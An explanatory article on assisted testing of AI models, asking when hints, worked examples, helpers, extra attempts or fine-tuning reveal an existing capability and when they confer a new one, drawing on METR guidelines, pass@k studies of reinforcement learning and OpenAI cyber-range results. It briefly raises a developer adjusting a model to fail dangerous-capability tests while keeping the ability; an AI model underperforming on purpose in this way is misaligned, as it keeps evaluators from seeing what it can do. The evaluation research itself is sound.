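# Revealing Existing Capability versus Conferring New Capability in Assisted Tests of AI Models

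## Why a model under test is given help

Assisted testing measures the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) model while giving it help that ordinary tests do not include. The help can be a line of advice, a solved example, a partner who comments on the model's attempts, or a short course of extra training. Evaluators give this help because a model's score without it often understates what the model can do. But help makes the result harder to interpret. When a model fails a task alone and then succeeds with help, the help may have revealed a capability the model already had, or it may have conferred a new one by supplying the part of the solution that the model could not produce.

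A capability here is what a model can do, as opposed to what it happens to do on one prompt, though researchers disagree about how to make that exact. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. A prompt is everything such a model receives as input before it answers: the instructions, the question, and any hints or examples the evaluator adds. A prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, alters the model's parameters. These are the internal numbers that determine its output, so the effect of fine-tuning remains after the examples are removed.

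### What the tests are for

Developers test their models before release partly to find out whether the models could help somebody do serious harm. Evaluators give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add protections, such as making it decline certain requests from the general public. Developers test and fix the model repeatedly before deciding whether to release it. Governments run such tests too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers and has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

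When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because it shows only that the model did not demonstrate the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released in September 2026, similarly describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out behaviour that the testers never saw.

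### Why a failure is ambiguous

A model can score zero for reasons that have little to do with skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists many of them in its testing guidelines. A model may refuse on ethical grounds, wrongly state that it has no internet access, or wait for a go-ahead that will not come. It may submit an easier version of the task with most of its budget unused, or interpret an ambiguous instruction in a reasonable way that the scorer did not intend. A bug in the test software may also cut off part of the instructions.

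METR calls failures of this kind "spurious", meaning that they are easy to fix and that the same fix works on practically any set of tasks. It contrasts them with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, where there is no obvious fix and nobody knows whether the model could easily learn the skill. METR puts "tradeoffs" between the two, where a correction that helps on one task hurts on another. A typical example is an agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step. These categories are useful, but they are METR's informed guesses from experience, and it had not confirmed by experiment that they behave as described.

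The required answer format can greatly affect a model's score. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Most models, including the strongest, struggled to return their answers as the list of separate solutions that the scoring program expected, and the researchers had to write rules to repair the output. The same contest let outside teams build systems around small models. The organisers' own baseline, built on one such model, scored 9.40 on the automatic measure, less than half the 19.79 that the best entry scored with the same model. Sánchez and colleagues attributed such gains to better handling of the output and of decoding, the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the model's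 predictions.

A model that scores zero without help may have the ability being tested or may lack it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one if one compares only demonstrated behaviour. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change something and observe the result.

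### What evaluators add

This work is usually called elicitation, and the evaluator uses it to try to get from a model what somebody else might get from it later. METR gives three reasons for doing this. People may modify a model to improve its performance after it is released or stolen. Even if nobody can modify it, the many users of a popular model will try many prompts, and no evaluator can anticipate the cleverest ones. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

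Elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to research cited in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't report the elicitation used as a claim about a testing configuration. The EU's code of practice for AI also requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

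Help comes in several forms, and they differ in how much of the solution they can carry.

A hint is text that narrows the search for a solution without being presented as the solution. "Check your units" and "the error is in line 40" are both hints. A worked example, or demonstration, is a solved task of the same kind, which the evaluator puts in the prompt before the test item.

A helper is a person, another model or a program that helps the model during a test. UK AISI's list of techniques includes setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. A helper can respond to what the model has just written, which a hint fixed in advance cannot do. This makes the helper more useful but also gives it more chances to give away the answer.

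A teaching phase is a period of instruction or training between two tests. If the training is fine-tuning, the evaluator tests a slightly different model the second time.

Some help adds no information about the task at all. An evaluator can simply let the model try again. The unaided success rate is the share of attempts in which the model succeeds with no help, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

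$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with an unaided success rate of 2 percent (its pass@1) has a pass@50 of about 64 percent and a pass@100 of about 87 percent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe such behaviours as lying in the tail of what a model produces, where a single attempt will usually miss them but more attempts turn them up. However, pass@k counts a success even when nobody without the answer key could pick out the one right attempt out of 50.

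### One problem, three kinds of help

Suppose a test contains this question: what remainder does $2^{1003}$ leave on division by 101? (The example is invented, and today's models would find it easy. It stands in for a problem at the edge of some model's ability.)

The quick method uses Fermat's little theorem. If $p$ is a prime number that does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. Since 101 is prime, $2^{100}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 101, and so does $2^{1000}$, which equals $(2^{100})^{10}$. The remaining factor is $2^3$, so the answer is 8.

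A model may fail a question on a single unaided attempt, then answer it correctly when the evaluator makes one addition to the prompt. How much this success shows about the model's existing capability depends on what was added.

The evaluator adds an instruction about the answer format: "Give your answer as three digits, with leading zeros." The model writes 008 and the scoring program accepts it. The instruction gives no mathematical help. It implies that the answer is below 1,000, but the question already guarantees a remainder below 101. Every step of the reasoning therefore came from the model, which suggests that it could solve the problem all along. The evaluator can check by reading the first attempt, which may well end in a correct but badly formatted 8. The model may also have passed the second time by luck. A model that solves the problem on one unaided attempt in five will fail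 and then pass 16 percent of the time, even if the added instruction has no effect, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence without an estimate of the unaided success rate.

The evaluator next adds the instruction "Use Fermat's little theorem." A success shows that the model could recall what the theorem states, since the prompt gave only its name, and could apply it to an exponent that does not fit it neatly. It does not show whether the model would have thought of the theorem, which is most of the difficulty on many problems. Under METR's guidelines, a failure is spurious if adding the same text to every task's prompt would fix it, and real if the model needed a hint specific to the task. By that rule, the format instruction fixes a spurious failure, because it can be added to every question in the test, while naming the theorem compensates for a real one. Adding "Consider which standard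 theorems apply before you calculate" to every prompt would be permissible.

The rule is workable, but it does not settle what the model could do before the help, because one success with the hint is compatible with two different cases. If the model uses Fermat on one unaided attempt in thirty, the hint makes a rare behavior common, which is close to what Li and Liu count as elicitation, though they write about training rather than hints. If the model never uses Fermat in ten thousand unaided attempts, the hint has contributed something the model was not going to find.

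Finally, the evaluator gives the model the key step: "Note that $2^{1000}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 101." The model then has only to split off the last three factors and multiply 1 by 8. Its success shows that it can do this, but not whether it could have found the key step itself. Strong help can remove the cause of a failure, but it can also hide it. The first failure may have been a matter of format, in which case the model needed only a note about leading zeros, and the evaluator gave it the mathematics instead.

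One way to compare such additions is by their information content, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one of 32 equally likely theorems takes five bits, because halving 32 five times leaves one. In general, learning that something with probability $q$ is true conveys $-\log_2 q$ bits. The same words can therefore convey different amounts of information to different models. A model that already gave Fermat a probability of one half gets only one bit from the name. Donoway and colleagues interpret a model's training loss, its penalty for poor predictions, as the number of bits needed to convey the right answers to a model that makes those predictions.

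*Bits That Count*, a study of fine-tuning presented in 2026, found that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single training example can in many cases unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

### The two errors and their costs

An evaluator who mistakes a conferred capability for a revealed one overstates what the model can do. In the key-step version, they would report that the model solves problems about remainders, when the evidence covers only the last line of one. The opposite mistake understates the model's capability. An evaluator making it would attribute the model's success after the format instruction to coaching and leave the score at zero. METR warns that its own procedure gives too high a figure if evaluators wrongly excuse failures as spurious, and may give too low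 a figure if they misclassify failures that were easy to fix.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false positive when evaluators overestimate a dangerous capability, and a false negative when they fail to detect one that exists. A false positive can delay a developer or lead it to add an unnecessary safeguard, and it can deprive users of a service that would not have harmed them. A false negative may allow a dangerous model to be released without the protections that a correct result would have triggered. Anyone who happens to find the right prompt can then use the capability. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources might unlock a latent capability with very little data and computing power, whereas a capability that must be taught presents a higher and more predictable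 barrier.

METR's guidelines make false negatives less likely. Evaluators may not exclude or repeat runs at their discretion if doing so lowers the total score, and they must meet strict conditions before declaring a success spurious. Time pressure makes false negatives more likely because it limits how many kinds of help evaluators can try. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its procedure within a month. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

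A single test result can lead to either error, depending on how refusals are counted. One of OpenAI's biology tests for Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company treats 80 percent, the score of an expert consensus, as the level that signals concern. Astra scored 63.33 percent, but it had declined to answer, or to answer fully, a large number of questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as successes, the score rose to 90.00 percent, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. The lower score reflects what Astra could do only if it could have answered none of the refused questions, and the higher score only if it could have answered them all. Astra would reach 80 percent if it could have answered ten of them.

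## What it means to have a capability already

How many of the refused biology questions Astra could have answered depends on both the model and what "could" means. Similarly, to decide whether a hint revealed a capability or conferred one, an evaluator needs an account of what it means for the model to have had the capability before the hint. Researchers use at least five such accounts, which mostly agree about a model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format, and disagree about three harder cases.

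The earlier question about the remainder when $2^{1003}$ is divided by 101 can illustrate all of them. Suppose the prompt contains a complete recipe: start with 1, double it, subtract 101 whenever the result exceeds 100, and stop after 1,003 doublings. A model that can double and subtract will reach 8 without any number theory. Or suppose a program picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. Each guess has a 1 percent chance of being right, but the program has a 92 percent chance of picking 8 at least once in 256 attempts. Or suppose a model fails every time but becomes reliable after brief training on twenty solved examples.

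### Aristotle's two kinds of potential

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), book II, chapter 5, Aristotle separates two ways of being a potential knower. Any human being is one because humans can learn, though an untaught person first needs instruction, which changes them. Someone who has studied grammar but is not thinking about it is a potential knower in a different way, since they can use the knowledge whenever they wish, without further instruction, provided nothing external prevents them.

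Conferring a capability corresponds to the instruction, and revealing one corresponds to the occasion to use it. The quick learner is like the untaught person, and a model that knows an answer but refuses to give it is like the grammarian. In people, the two states are usually easy to tell apart because years of schooling separate them. With a language model, a paragraph of text or a few examples might either confer a capability or reveal one. It is also unclear what counts as an external obstacle, since a model's habit of refusing comes from training and is stored in the same parameters as its capabilities.

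### Some prompt produces the behaviour

The most common working definition is that a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to do the task reliably. This definition handles refusals and formatting errors well, because failing on one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. It also suits a developer who worries about what millions of users might discover by chance.

The definition is too broad, though. The prompt "Whatever the question, answer 8" produces the right answer to the remainder question. Requiring success on many different questions rules out that prompt and the guesser, but not the recipe, which works for any exponent. A long enough prompt could contain a whole textbook, so a quick learner that learns from text as well as from training would also count as having had the capability all along. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a capability under this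 definition, because another prompt might work even after a hundred have failed.

### The model would succeed if it tried

Philosophers have long tried to define ability with an "if". G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "she could have done otherwise" may just mean that she would have, had she chosen to. Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis adapts this idea to machine-learning models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably gives correct outputs across many questions when it "tries". They count a model as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, without implying that the model has a will.

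An evaluator can check whether a model is trying by altering the question. If a model that answers 8 is trying to find the remainder, its answer should change to 16 when the exponent becomes 1,004 and stay at 8 when only the wording changes. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and scores the rest. In Astra's biology test, discarding the 16 refusals that lowered its score leaves 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86 percent, which is above OpenAI's 80 percent level of concern. That figure is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were no harder for Astra than the others.

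The guesser fails this check because its answer varies when nothing relevant has changed. The quick learner does not yet have the capability either, since Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model. But they accept success after very light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model.

The recipe is a harder case to judge. The model's answer changes with the exponent but not with the wording, so the model appears to be finding remainders successfully. An evaluator could plant an error in the recipe, such as telling the model to stop after 1,002 doublings, which gives 4. If the model still answers 8, it has shown that it can do more than follow the steps. If it answers 4, it may lack the number theory, or it may just be following the prompt.

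Models that never try a task also pose a problem. Suppose a developer trained a model so that no prompt could make it attempt some harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest a possible amendment, which is to look for another action that the model could attempt and that would amount to doing the task.

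### When the test creates the property

C. B. Martin described a deeper problem with conditional definitions in 1994. He imagined a dead wire connected to a device that detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately switches the current on. The statement "If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow" is true even though the wire is dead. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the moment of contact. Philosophers call dispositions like these "finkish" because testing for them makes them appear or disappear.

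Fine-tuning can be finkish in this way. An evaluator who trains the quick learner on twenty examples and then tests it will get correct answers. The statement "if we ran this procedure, the model would succeed" was true from the beginning, even though the procedure created the skill it was supposed to detect.

In 1997 David Lewis proposed a revision that requires the object to keep the internal property underlying its response throughout the test. Prompting satisfies this condition because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning does not automatically satisfy it, since the evaluator would have to show that the relevant part of the model was there before.

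A helper who gives away an answer creates a different problem, which philosophers call mimicry. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a noise when somebody strikes it, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the noise and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it, but it isn't fragile, because it's the man who breaks it.

### The machinery is there

Lewis's repair suggests looking inside the model. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which had not appeared in training. Under their definition of a capability, which does not mention prompts, a model can alter a concept such as colour if, starting from any class of picture it has seen, it can produce the class that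 differs only in that concept.

Park and colleagues followed the models through training and found two phases. In the first, the ordinary input did not produce small blue circles, but the researchers could produce them with a latent intervention, which means directly changing the numbers inside the network. In the second, the ordinary input worked too. So the model had the capability before ordinary input could elicit it.

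This is good evidence that hidden capabilities can exist in a toy setting with a few shapes and colours. Park and colleagues hypothesise that the same is true of generative models in general. An account based on machinery would also classify the hard cases sensibly, if anyone could apply it to a large model. The guesser has no machinery for remainders, and the recipe-follower has only the machinery for doubling and subtracting. The quick learner might have most of the parts without the connections between them, and the account does not specify how complete the machinery must be.

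An intervention can supply information. Someone who searches through thousands of changes to a model's internals until it produces the right picture has contributed some of the information in that picture. An account of capability therefore needs to limit the interventions it allows, as well as the prompts.

### The failure has a cheap fix

METR's distinction between spurious and real bottlenecks amounts to another account, in which a model has a capability if the only failures preventing it from showing that capability are spurious, meaning they have an easy and general fix.

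METR turns this into a procedure with two sets of tasks. Evaluators first work on a development set, where they fix spurious failures and make an honest effort to fix real ones. They then run the model on a separate test set, where they may correct spurious failures, rerun the task or count the run as a success, but must count any remaining real failures as failures. The guidelines give three signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious: an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it recurs in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

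The recipe fails METR's test because it helps with only one kind of task. That result depends on how broad the evaluation is. If every question concerned remainders, the same recipe would help with all of them, and an evaluator could mistake the lack of it for a spurious bottleneck. METR guards against this mistake by insisting that a fix should work on practically all other tasks. Its guidelines also provide some protection against guessers by advising evaluators to be suspicious of scores that swing wildly between runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

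A small amount of training would fix the quick learner's failures, which counts towards calling them spurious. But METR also describes spurious failures as unrelated to the model's underlying capability, which is circular because it assumes that we already know what that capability is. In practice, the judgment depends on how much work the fix takes and how generally it applies, and these measure the help a model needs. That fits METR's stated purpose of estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which is as much a forecast about a modified model as a description of the present one.

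### It succeeds at least once in k attempts

Under the last account, which relies on pass@k, a model can solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in k attempts, for some suitably large k. One advantage is that anyone can measure this. Pass@k is also central to a long dispute about reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution. If it scores much better afterwards, the training may have conferred a capability, or it may have revealed one that was already in the base model, meaning the model before RLVR.

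Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training reveals capability the base model already has. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis and engine, which a team mostly keeps for a season while it finds large gains in aerodynamics. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat training on millions of solved mathematics examples, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. The essay concedes that this kind of training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

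Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the argument a measurable form. It has four premises:

1. A model can solve a problem if it gets the answer at least once in a large but affordable number of attempts.
2. Those correct answers come from correct reasoning and not from luck.
3. Given that many attempts, the base model solves nearly everything the trained model solves, and often more.
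4. If training had conferred new capabilities, the trained model would solve more problems than the base model at the same k.

It follows that RLVR, as researchers currently practise it, makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones.

Yue and colleagues tested base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one run, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of the same problems and no others.

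MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, was an exception to this pattern. Each of the six training methods that Yue and colleagues tried there produced a model that scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, between 96.4 and 97.4 percent compared with 96.2. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. So pass@k can detect new capabilities when training supplies solutions.

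#### Luck and very large k

The size of k matters a great deal. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually write any proof, and so would a program that picks words at random. Yue and colleagues concede this for "astronomically large" k but reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

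But a model can sometimes guess the right answer within a realistic number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would solve about 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess uniformly, but Yue and colleagues still guarded against lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, then read the solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining problems. The base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge. It did the same for 24 of the 25 problems checked from the hardest solvable ones in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The GSM8K check is convincing, but the AIME check is less so because it covers only six problems.

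#### The reply from ProRL

The ProRL team, which had trained a small model with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, took the opposite view. In Wu and colleagues' summary, the team held that the base model catches up only in fields where its earlier training was already good, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend reasoning in other fields. Four members of the ProRL team also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which tested ProRL's models problem by problem, with thousands of attempts at most of them.

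The results give ProRL some support. Its second version solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, and 39 of them were outside mathematics, which is where the ProRL team had expected the gains. But it also failed to solve 175 problems that the base model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL version was right 96 percent of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem.

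Some of the losses are hard to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, the base model reached 93.3 percent with 8,192 attempts, ahead of ProRL's 83.3 percent. Guessing uniformly at random would score above 99.9 percent with that many attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning unless someone reads the solutions. Wu and colleagues note that checking only final answers may accept solutions with bad reasoning, and that even rare mistakes like this matter when the number of attempts is large.

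#### New evidence in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the fourth premise in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts has a pass@256 of almost 100 percent. More training on that problem cannot raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces and so cause losses on other problems. A fall in total pass@256 may therefore hide real gains.

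Chen and colleagues looked for those gains in 265 problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of them at least once, and at the end of training it still solved 38. It also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start.

Many of the 70 gains may be noise. A problem whose true success rate is 0.3 percent both before and after training has a 46 percent chance of producing no successes in the first 256 attempts and a 54 percent chance of producing at least one in the next 256. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the success rate had not changed, a single success would fall in the later batch half the time, but five successes would all fall there about 3 percent of the time. Only 3 of the 70 problems had five or more successes. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because the base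 model had answered 32 of the lost problems correctly at least five times.

The other experiment is stronger evidence of new capability. It trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With no successes to reward, the training could only make the failed attempts less likely. The model could already solve some of these problems occasionally, though, because a model with a 5 percent success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

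In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary training often gets stuck at this point. GRPO, a common RLVR method, scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving failures a negative score regardless of how the rest of the group did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer.

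Cai and colleagues overcame the obstacle with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems, ten that it rarely solved and ten that it had not solved in 256 attempts, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. These models come close to being real examples of quick learners, because they lacked some capabilities by the pass@256 standard and gained them from only twenty solutions per round followed by reinforcement learning.

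There is still little evidence from inside the models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved behaviour by changing the final distribution of outputs and did not reshape the internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. This fits the view that RLVR mostly reveals existing capability, at least for arithmetic.

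The experiments support Yue and colleagues' position on most problems, but they count against the claim that RLVR never adds anything. They all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to the much longer training that leading developers can afford. Part of the dispute is about what counts as having a capability. On the graph-colouring task, training conferred a capability if we judge a model on one attempt, but only revealed it if we allow 2,048 attempts.

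### A working definition

Under each account, a model has a capability if it succeeds when given some form of help. The accounts differ in the help they allow, which may be any prompt, many attempts, a general fix or a change to the network's internals. Whether a model has a capability therefore depends on the help allowed, and a usable definition should require anyone who claims a capability to specify that help.

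More exactly, let $s(M,T,h)$ be the success rate of model $M$ on tasks of kind $T$ with help $h$, and let $B$ be the set of all permitted forms of help. The model has the capability relative to $B$ if

$$\max_{h \in B} s(M,T,h) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a success rate chosen in advance and well above what guessing would achieve with the same help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses a similar threshold for reliable success, along with a second one near zero below which a task is effectively impossible for the model. Between the two lie tasks that a model solves occasionally, and for these it is better to report the rate than to force a yes or no.

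Help given during a test reveals a capability if the model already had it relative to $B$, and confers one if it did not. The budget has to specify:

- how many attempts the model gets, and who or what picks out the correct one (the choice itself supplies information, which a later section counts);
- what text the evaluator may add, and whether it must suit every task or may describe a method for this one;
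- how many solved examples the model may see, and how much training it may receive;
- what a helper may know about the test items, and whether anyone may alter the model's internal state.

This definition settles the hard cases. A model that needs the recipe can find remainders if the budget includes written methods, but not if it allows only general instructions. The guesser succeeds at $k = 256$ if someone with the answer key picks out the correct answer, but so would any other guesser, so it never clears a threshold set above chance. The quick learner has the capability if the budget includes twenty examples and some training. Aristotle's untaught person, unlike his grammarian, needs a budget that includes a teacher.

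Evaluators should fix the budget before they see the results and base it on the help that people will actually have. Otherwise, they could get any verdict by choosing a convenient budget. If a developer is going to publish a model's parameters, the budget should include fine-tuning, because anyone will be able to do it. If customers can only send prompts, the budget can leave fine-tuning out unless theft of the parameters is a serious possibility. Even with a suitable budget, evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a capability if they don't search thoroughly through the kinds of help the budget allows.

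## Hints of increasing strength

An evaluator can arrange budgets of help in order, so that each one allows everything the previous one allowed and something more. A graded-hint test does this on a small scale. The test-taker first attempts a task with no help. The evaluator then adds help in fixed steps and records the weakest step at which the test-taker succeeds. Let $h_0$ stand for no help and $h_1, h_2, \dots$ for hints of increasing strength. In the notation of the working definition, the result for model $M$ on tasks of kind $T$ is

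$$j^* = \min\{\,j : s(M,T,h_j) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The evaluator doesn't have to decide whether any particular hint reveals a capability or confers one. A reader who would allow a hint that names a method, but not one that gives its steps, can check whether the model succeeded before it was given the steps.

### From children to models

Psychologists developed this design for testing children. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky objected to tests that counted only what a child could do alone. He described two children who both performed like eight-year-olds on their own. Given a leading question or the first step of a solution, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called this gap between a child's unaided and guided performance the zone of proximal development.

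In the 1980s, the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed a procedure called graduated prompting, which fixed how much guidance an examiner should give, something Vygotsky had not done. A child worked on puzzles such as completing a series of letters. Whenever the child got stuck, the examiner gave the next hint from a prepared list, which ran from general advice to a full demonstration of the solution. The score was the number of hints the child needed before solving such puzzles alone, and a low score indicated that the child learned readily.

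The hint count measures learning in a child, who remembers hints from one puzzle to the next. If the evaluator clears a language model's conversation between tasks and leaves its parameters unchanged, the model retains nothing, so the count measures how much of the solution the evaluator had to supply.

A test-taker who gets several hints in a row on one problem can also learn from wrong answers. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, tested a tutoring program that gives successive hints on 41 people, who answered about 22 percent more questions with hints than without. One participant, asked for the biological kingdom of two organisms, answered "worms". The participant changed this to "bacteria" after one hint and to "fungus" after a second, which mentioned athlete's foot and thrush. The second hint helped, but by then the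 participant had also ruled out bacteria, and there are only a few kingdoms. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by starting a fresh attempt at each step.

### Three amounts of help on a cyber range

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) gives a full example with AI models. It describes tests on a cyber range, an emulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI built two scenarios. The larger one imitated the network of a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine and had to chain several known weaknesses to reach sensitive data stored elsewhere. The smaller scenario, designed to be easier, had two machines with a short path between them.

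Each model faced each scenario with three amounts of help:

- the goal and a login key, with nothing else;
- a rough plan of how to achieve the goal;
- partial solver code, meaning part of a program that solves the scenario.

OpenAI ran 30 trials at each level of help on the retailer scenario and 16 on the smaller one. It reported pass@12 for the first two conditions and pass@1 for the solver code.

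No model solved either scenario unaided or with the plan. With the solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both, and OpenAI said they solved the retailer scenario with "reasonably high accuracy". Two older models, o1 and o3-mini, solved only the smaller scenario with the code. OpenAI noted that they did not always read the code properly in the retailer scenario.

OpenAI also recorded milestones, such as finding a particular password on the way to the data. On the retailer network, o3 and o4-mini did not get far alone. With the plan, they reached considerably more milestones but got stuck when they had to run their own commands on the web server, which they managed only with the solver code. OpenAI inferred that neither model posed a high risk of carrying out cyber operations autonomously, because neither could solve a scenario without being given code.

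The contrast between the plan and the code is convincing. Pass@12 gives a model twelve chances and pass@1 gives it one, so the metrics favoured the conditions in which the models failed. Refusals do not explain the failures on the retailer network either, because OpenAI also tested versions it had trained not to refuse.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time, and 30 times in a row 21 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent level, thirty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5 percent, and a model with that rate would succeed at least once in twelve attempts about 70 percent of the time. A measured pass@12 of zero therefore does not show that the true pass@12 is close to zero, and the difference would matter to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

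The extra milestones mostly reflect the content of the plan, though they do show that the models could follow it. OpenAI explained that the hints named the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to approach them, and a model that has been told where to look will reach the milestone for looking there. The point at which the models stopped is more informative, because the plan did not get them past it. On the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help and failed only at the final exploit. It had already found the route, so a plan could add little, and it still failed when given a plan.

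The test cannot determine how much of the code the models needed. Several levels of help lie between a rough plan and part of a working program, such as naming the technique for the difficult point or supplying one technical detail. o3 may have lacked a single fact, or it may have been unable to write any of the decisive part. OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable for an attack that no human guides, given the tools it used at the time. It is less reassuring about an attacker who already has such code and wants a model to run it, because the solver-code condition comes close to testing that case, and both new models passed.

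### What later models did

Seven months after o3 came out, a newer model could apparently do alone what o3 could not do with a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports results for four models, the oldest from November 2025, on 15 cyber range scenarios. All four passed both of the original scenarios. A pass required at least one success in 16 trials, and OpenAI gave a single result per model and scenario, with no separate results for hints.

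OpenAI still used hints in its analysis. One newer scenario required a model to reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program and find a way to exploit it. OpenAI removed and restored pieces of guidance and found that earlier models succeeded only when given specific technical details about the program, which GPT-5.3-Codex did not need. This finding is more useful than a bare pass because it identifies the part of the solution that the older models lacked. The same method could have shown what GPT-5.3-Codex lacked in the three scenarios it failed.

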